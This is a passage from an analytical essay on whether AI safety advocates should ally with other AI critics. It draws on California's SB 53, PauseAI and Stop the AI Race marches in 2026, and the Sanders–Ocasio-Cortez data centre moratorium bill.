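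Ball was right that a smaller bill could succeed. Before the signing, he put its chance of success at roughly 75 per cent (Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 to 0. Pelosi said the law had moved much closer to what she wanted, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, another critic of SB 1047, said many people in the industry preferred it to a stricter bill in New York (Times of San Diego, 2025). Even the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, found something to like in the law (*California's AI law works by staying narrow*).

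But Alexander had asked about a *slightly* weaker bill, and SB 53 is far weaker. A company can run its own safety tests, see a model fail them and release it anyway, as Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out. The law holds companies to whatever safety framework they publish, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But there is no systematic way to check that they comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious attorney general. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes that complaint, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Even after the concessions, some of the industry's biggest names put millions into a last attempt to stop the bill, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

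SB 53 is also poor evidence that safety advocates can manage without the left. Economic Security California Action, the group behind CalCompute, co-sponsored it too and celebrated its signing in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025). The small trade at the centre of SB 1047 therefore survived the veto. It is hard to say whether a transparency bill would have passed if nobody had tried the tougher one first, since the experts' report came out of the argument over SB 1047. The law supports Ball's view of what could pass, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the narrow path is enough for someone who thinks these models could kill everyone.

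In March 2026 the White House proposed a national AI policy that would override state rules. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it "strongly supports" the proposal and praised what it offered on digital replicas and licensing, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. Eighteen months earlier, the union had been asking California to pass its own safety law. The union has its own priorities and had not promised to keep defending such laws, so safety advocates who want its help will have to ask for it one measure at a time.

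### One demand and nothing else

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, want a very large coalition united only by support for banning it. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain why they rejected suggestions to simplify their message by opposing AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons. They argue that a ban needs support from people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools, and that taking positions on those issues would drive many of them away. They encourage anyone who cares about those issues to work on them separately.

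Their precedent is the Cold War. East and West each thought the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. This let them set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agree on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, while still opposing each other over everything else.

This rules out Wiblin's large bill but leaves room for the actors who wrote to Newsom. It also avoids most of Barnett's objections, because nobody has to support a rule they think is badly aimed. But it gives little to partners who don't believe in superintelligence, so they need another reason to want the same thing. People who campaign against data centres have one, since a halt to training larger models would presumably mean fewer new data centres. Illustrators have less to gain, because a ban on superintelligence would leave today's image generators running.

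By 2026 Alexander was recommending this kind of alliance to his readers. In *Open Thread 441*, from early July, he announced a protest in San Francisco on 11 July, where marchers would ask the heads of AI companies to commit publicly to a pause if all the other major companies, including Chinese ones, did the same. He expected the marchers to be "about half from our conspiracy", his joking name for AI safety advocates, and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". He thought this "is how this basically has to work". Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, quoted the remark on 7 July while inviting people to the march, and said the coalition included 13 groups.

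Alexander gave no argument for "has to", but one argument is that few people fear extinction enough to spend a Saturday marching about it, and many more dislike something else about AI. In *You Should Come to The AI Protest* (2026), Ronak Mehta accepted that some marchers would be there because of water use or child safety, but stressed that the protest itself was about a conditional pause.

Some safety advocates do not find that reassuring enough. The LessWrong user philh wants companies to stop making language models smarter but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), he had mixed feelings about a joint march in February because it seemed to him too much like a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. This is Ball's warning on a smaller scale, and a carefully worded demand only partly addresses it, because passers-by also hear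 the chants. In *Open Thread 428*, the chants Alexander remembered from a march that spring were about Orwell and the surveillance state.

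## What happened when AI safety groups joined with other critics?

Since 2023, the campaign group PauseAI has been recruiting people with different complaints about AI. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May of that year, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore existential risk, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has branches in more than a dozen countries. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation that works with the others only informally.

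PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to work on the largest general-purpose AI models until developers can do it safely and under democratic control. According to its *FAQ*, almost all existing AI would stay legal, and most members consider themselves techno-optimists. Members may use AI in their campaigning, because PauseAI doesn't want "purity spirals about being against AI". People can join because they fear extinction, cyberattacks or damage to democracy, as long as they want the pause, so PauseAI is in effect an alliance around a single demand.

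Under PauseAI's code of conduct, protesters also pledge to stay peaceful, obey the law and avoid offensive language. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI head Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that the 20-year-old suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server, a chat forum open to anyone. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had reportedly also written blog posts about existential risk, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. If so, the attack shows a danger of running an open forum, but it isn't evidence that allies with other grievances are especially dangerous.

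### An early warning about PauseAI's allies

In a comment on *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), a question Eevee posted on the EA Forum, Matrice Jacobine complained that PauseAI was copying the climate movement without understanding it. Scientists agree far more about climate change than about AI risk, so Jacobine expected protests about extinction to persuade few passers-by, and thought this was why many in PauseAI were trying to gather every kind of opponent of AI. Such a coalition might fight over image generators, which have little to do with extinction. It might also strengthen the largest companies, which can buy licences for training data, and weaken independent researchers who depend on open datasets.

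Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, replied that PauseAI focused on a pause, which would help every cause opposed to AI. Jacobine disagreed, arguing that halting only the largest models would do almost nothing for people with other worries, and that restricting anything smaller would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

That is roughly right for illustrators but less convincing for people in other occupations who fear for their jobs, because future models will probably be able to do more of their work than current ones can. An office workers' union therefore has more to gain from a pause than the artists who started the argument in 2022 do.

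A commenter called Jason made a better case for the coalition. He noted that most alternatives to a pause, such as registers of models and chips, would interest only people worried about extinction, whereas other critics could count a pause as a win. He also wondered whether safety advocates had enough influence to succeed alone. If their partners were strong enough to steer the coalition, safety advocates were probably too weak to achieve much without them. But that shows only that working alone is difficult, and safety advocates would still gain nothing from a coalition that used up its influence on image generators.

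Barnett also commented in the thread, and by then his main objection was to the pause itself. He thought AI's effects would probably be overwhelmingly good, so a delay would sacrifice large benefits. He would not accept a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but he would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the cut were about 10 points. He found a cut that large implausible, while Colbourn expected at least that much, so they disagreed mainly about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

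### Two kinds of march

PauseAI's largest experiment with a coalition was a march in London on 28 February 2026. It organised the march with several groups, including Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and Pull the Plug, which focuses on harms that AI already causes. Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. They wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI.

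The Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco, on 21 March and 11 July, were narrower. In March the group's only demand was the conditional pause that Alexander described to his readers, and it repeated that demand in July. PauseAI made nearly the same demand in its invitation to the London march, so the San Francisco and London marches differed mainly in who organised them and who spoke.

| | London, 28 February | San Francisco, 21 March | San Francisco, 11 July |
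|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | PauseAI, Pull the Plug, Assemble and others | Stop the AI Race | Stop the AI Race, with a coalition of 13 groups |
| Demand to company heads | Support a pause if everyone else pauses | Commit to a pause if everyone else pauses | The same as in March |
| Other aims | Citizens' assemblies, action on present harms | None | None |
| Estimated crowd | About 300 | Dozens to nearly 200 | Low hundreds |

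PauseAI (2026) put the London crowd at more than 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands", far above any other estimate. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters in San Francisco in March, but Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200.

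These crowds are too similar, and the cities too different, to show which kind of march attracts more people. PauseAI's own record in London is more useful. Its largest protest there before the coalition, in June 2025, drew fewer than 50 people. Miller (2026) reported in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that attendance was doubling about every seven months, which would have meant roughly 110 people by the end of February. He also thought PauseAI and Pull the Plug had each brought about 150 people. Another marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had outnumbered PauseAI by three to one, which would make PauseAI's share about 75. On either estimate, PauseAI brought close to the number it might have drawn alone, and its partners at least doubled the crowd.

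### What the mixture did to the message

The London speakers strayed from the demand. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. In the crowd, Transformer spoke to an illustrator who had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", and to many people who were worried about data centres and their water use. A marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence denied being a luddite, but did not want to "promote the extinction of humanity".

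The LessWrong user who had found the march too much like a general left-wing protest heard only a few references to extinction. After the march, people sat at tables to discuss their fears about AI. Half the people at his table were mostly worried about extinction, but in the closing summary it was just the first item in a long list. At another table, the point everyone could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

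Other people took away a message closer to the one PauseAI wanted. The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK went partly as a mother and a creative worker who relies on technology in her job. She did not think the placards were anti-technology and wrote that the marchers "were asking for a pause". Her account suggests that people can still understand the demand when the programme is mixed, at least if they are paying attention to it.

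Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, called the march a great success in bringing together two camps that had long been at odds. He accepted that a movement needs to keep shaping its message if some of its members don't understand the worst risks, but he thought it helped that the group's main policy was in its name. He also treated fears about jobs and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and as a "stepping stone" to thinking about extinction. It is hard to tell from a single march whether many people go on from those fears to thinking about extinction.

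In San Francisco, the narrow demand attracted the novelist Robin Sloan (2026), who wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march about "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He joined because the organisers wanted something definite that the companies could conceivably do. He also thought a pause would be worthwhile even if the danger was less than existential, so a narrow demand can also appeal to people who don't expect AI to kill them.

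Most of the March crowd probably did fear extinction, though. One speaker thought most people there believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and that virtually all of them had come because they knew someone else who was going. Transformer described them as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white, with signs full of in-jokes. In London, by contrast, the marchers Transformer asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon hadn't been following it, although it had been in the headlines all week. The coalition had reached people outside the usual circle, but with a less clear message.

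### Did the marches change anything?

The companies have moved some way towards the conditional demand. Trazzi's group made such a pause the main request of its protest outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, and in January 2026 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would be open to one. By July, the Anthropic Institute had said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, in a passage Sloan quoted. In September, according to Barmann (2026) in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, endorsed slowing the race.

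There is no good evidence that the marches caused any of this. Many Anthropic employees already took the danger seriously, and a company gives up little by promising to stop if everyone else stops while its rivals carry on. Such promises could still be useful, because in Grace's game, with a 50 per cent chance of destruction, both players keep holding back only if each expects the other to.

The San Francisco protests did not keep growing either. About two dozen people came to a rally by the same campaign outside a technology conference on 17 September, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The rally was on a Thursday morning, which probably reduced turnout.

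Support for PauseAI grew quickly in London that month. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by 2030. On 21 November, about 1,000 people marched from near the BBC's headquarters towards Downing Street to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

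Two weeks later, hundreds of people joined a separate march by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion along much the same route, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed data centres, stolen copyright, surveillance and misinformation as reasons to attend, but did not mention extinction. So in the autumn, a demand for a pause seems to have drawn more people than a list of present harms. The counts are rough, and two marches in a fortnight may have competed for the same people. Still, the result weakens the argument that safety advocates need other groups' help to draw a crowd.

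PauseAI UK's clearest political results came from lobbying. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, after the company released a model without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it. The institute got early access to the next major model a couple of months later. Miller reported these events without claiming that the letter led to the early access. PauseAI UK has since begun assembling a coalition of organisations behind a bill to make developers liable for harm, a measure that people worried about present harms could want as much as safety advocates do.

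### A ban on new data centres

In late March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two leading politicians of the American left, released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. They described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but it would only halt the building of data centres. Companies could still train new models in the ones they already have.

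The ban would last until Congress passed legislation to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity or utility prices. The bill would also impose broad export controls to stop AI development from moving to countries with fewer rules. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticised the bill for leaving "safe" and "effective" undefined and for omitting any route to an international treaty. Transformer gave it virtually no chance of becoming law. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

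For a safety advocate, the bill has roughly the fault Barnett warned about, because it restricts one input to AI but leaves companies free to improve their algorithms. It could still slow the largest training runs by making computing power scarcer. The conditions for ending the ban are more worrying, because the bill doesn't define "safe". A later Congress could meet the safety condition with a weak law and then focus on electricity bills, which more voters notice.

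The two sponsors also presented the bill differently. Sanders, who had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, talked at length about the risk of extinction. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but about deepfakes, electricity costs and the immigration agency ICE. Transformer predicted that Sanders would hand leadership of left-wing populism to Ocasio-Cortez, and questioned whether concern about extinction would continue under her.

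### Are safety advocates the junior partner?

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks concern about extinction will tend to lose out in such alliances when the partners' aims conflict, because labour and environmental groups have larger lobbies and more supporters than safety advocates. A broad movement could therefore drop the concern that safety advocates care about most. He also told Transformer that safety advocates' best assets are the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and he feared that a badly run popular movement would damage both.

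Signs of strain had already appeared by April. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to a pause. In primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates were on the opposite side from progressives who gave existential risk little weight.

Some safety advocates are reluctant to form these alliances for another reason. They think the measures that would really help, such as a treaty with China or strict limits on who can own AI chips, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger. If so, campaigning on water use or deepfakes is mostly a waste of time, even with loyal allies.

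Transformer published the opposite case in the spring. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argued that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. He thought the people who will fight hardest are those AI is already hurting, and that worrying about a job "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Transformer also cited a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. On this view, existential risk may not get onto the agenda unless it is raised alongside other causes.

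That poll supports Leicht's argument as much as McCoy's. If few people care about extinction, safety advocates need allies, but their allies also lose little by dropping the subject. The surge in London in September suggests that the public's priorities can change quickly when the news changes. That would be a reason for safety advocates to wait for such a change before giving up much to win partners.

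Sanders is the best example in support of McCoy's view. A reader who writes about the politics of data centres told Transformer that people believe Sanders about extinction because nobody suspects him of advertising for the technology industry, and that his attention to environmental concerns makes him more credible. Safety advocates could hardly gain that credibility on their own, but it depends heavily on one politician, who was 84 when he released the bill.

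Populists on the right have helped mainly by blocking federal limits on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill, after Republicans including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn turned against it. When the White House tried again in March 2026, the Texas Republican Angela Paxton argued that states must keep the power to legislate, and Transformer listed divisions among Donald Trump's supporters as one obstacle to a deal. Opponents of the freeze could each defend a different kind of state law, such as protections for children, for musicians or against catastrophes, without agreeing on a law of their own. The freeze threatened laws like SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the Senate vote.
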